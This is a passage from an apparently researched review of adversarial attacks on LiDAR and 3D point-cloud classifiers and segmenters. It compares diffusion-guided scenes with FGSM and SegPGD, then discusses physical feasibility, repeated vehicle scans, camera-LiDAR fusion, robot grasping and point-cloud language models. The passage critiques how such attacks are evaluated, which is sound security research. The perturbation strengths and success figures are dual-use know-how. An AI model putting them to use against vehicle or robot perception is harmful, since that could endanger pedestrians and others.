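| Guided, s = 6 | 46.8% | 40.1% | 1.02 | 108.6 |
| Guided, s = 10 | 64.2% | 58.4% | 1.38 | 136.1 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.016 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 0.23 | 109.8 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.120 | 63.2% | 77.5% | 2.39 | 207.5 |
| SegPGD, ε = 0.004 | 53.3% | 21.7% | 0.10 | 106.9 |
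| SegPGD, ε = 0.016 | 91.6% | 60.0% | 0.18 | 107.8 |

Stronger guidance does more damage but makes the scenes less realistic. Starting the pushes earlier has a similar effect. At s = 6, starting them a quarter of the way through instead of halfway increases the drop on RangeNet++ from 40.1% to 51.2%, but also raises FRID from 108.6 to 123.2.

The paper argues for diffusion partly by comparing the guided attack at s = 6 with SegPGD, a version of PGD for segmentation, at ε = 0.004. The two have similar FRID scores, and the guided attack transfers almost twice as well. But SegPGD at ε = 0.016 beats the strongest guided attack in every column, so by these measures perturbing a finished image is more effective.

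Bouras and colleagues reply that the two kinds of attack work under different rules, and their pictures do show noise in the strongly perturbed images but smooth surfaces in the guided ones. This difference could matter for a physical attack, because noise that varies from beam to beam would be very hard to build into a surface. But a guided scene would be no easier to build, since the attack may change the whole street, so these scenes are more useful for testing a network than for deceiving a vehicle.

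The low starting accuracy is a bigger problem. On the unguided scenes, CENet's mean IoU was only 9.19% and RangeNet++'s was 18.91%. CENet's score therefore fell from about 9% to 5% at s = 6. Bouras and colleagues argue that a relative drop isolates the effect of the attack, but networks that already fail on most classes may not behave as they would on real scans.

The results for single classes are more convincing. At s = 6, RangeNet++'s IoU fell from 68.5% to 31.3% for cars and from 66.2% to 25.0% for road. But even these drops reflect the network's errors only if each guided scene still matches its label map. If guidance has reshaped a kerb so much that a person would label it differently, a prediction that differs from the map is not necessarily wrong.

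Bouras and colleagues also tested this attack without a real sensor, using generated range images. Dai and Xiao used CAD collections, as did Zhao and colleagues, so none of the three studies shows that a diffusion attack still works when a real sensor scans the object. OBJVANISH comes closer, because it used generative 3D models to shape the attack and a real sensor to record it. But that sensor scanned real people with everyday objects, and the attack targeted detectors, not classifiers.

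### Later frames and other sensors

A vehicle scans an object repeatedly while approaching it, so missing the object in one scan doesn't necessarily cause an accident. Suppose an attack hides a pedestrian in 80% of scans and the sensor makes ten scans a second. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing the pedestrian for a full second would be $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%. Real misses tend to occur together, as they did in all 36 of Cao and colleagues' frames, so the true chance could be much higher. Studies should therefore report the longest run of misses and the distance at which the detector first finds the object.

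Mao and colleagues point out that missing a nearby object is far more dangerous than missing a distant one, although both may lower the usual detection scores by a similar amount.

Cameras add colour and texture that help identify objects. Radar works in most weather and measures speed directly. An attack on LiDAR alone leaves this evidence intact, but the vehicle's software still has to use it well. One detector that Zheng and colleagues tested uses both camera images and LiDAR scans, and it had the highest failure rate under mist, 95.3%. The paper describes adding mist only to the point clouds, so the camera images probably still showed the car clearly, but this detector's way of combining the sensors gave no protection.

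An attacker can also target cameras and LiDAR together. Zheng and colleagues describe an earlier attack, MSF-ADV, which used printed objects to mislead a driving system that combines the two sensors, with a success rate above 90%.

All of these studies are simulations or controlled tests, and none documents an attack on a vehicle in public traffic. Even the physical tests of LiDAR-Adv and OBJVANISH measured the detection software's output, not whether a self-driving car braked. To attribute a real crash to an adversarial object, investigators would need the recorded scans and evidence that the software detects an ordinary object of similar size in the same place.

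### Robots

Scans from an indoor robot resemble the benchmark data more than scans from a car do. Mao and colleagues note that indoor scans spread points fairly evenly over surfaces and that most objects get enough points. The scans are still partial, but a robot can often move its camera and look again, so an attack has to work from more viewpoints.

The real indoor scans in ScanObjectNN are therefore a better guide to attacks on robots than ModelNet40 is. However, the attacks tested on them altered the coordinates of stored scans, so the results don't show whether a physically altered object would still fool the classifier after a robot scanned it.

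Attacks on robot grasping need a measure of success different from wrong labels, because a gripper depends on an object's position and shape. A robot may pick up a mug after labelling it a vase, and a dent that leaves the label unchanged could still make the grasp fail. A useful experiment would 3D-print an adversarial object and an unaltered copy, have the robot scan both from several angles and try to pick them up, and count wrong labels and failed grasps separately.

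A successful attack is harder to define for language models that take point clouds as input, such as PointLLM, because they answer in free text instead of choosing from 40 classes. If such a model calls an armchair "a seat", the answer is vague but not wrong. Testers would have to decide in advance which answers count as errors and ask the same questions about the unaltered object.
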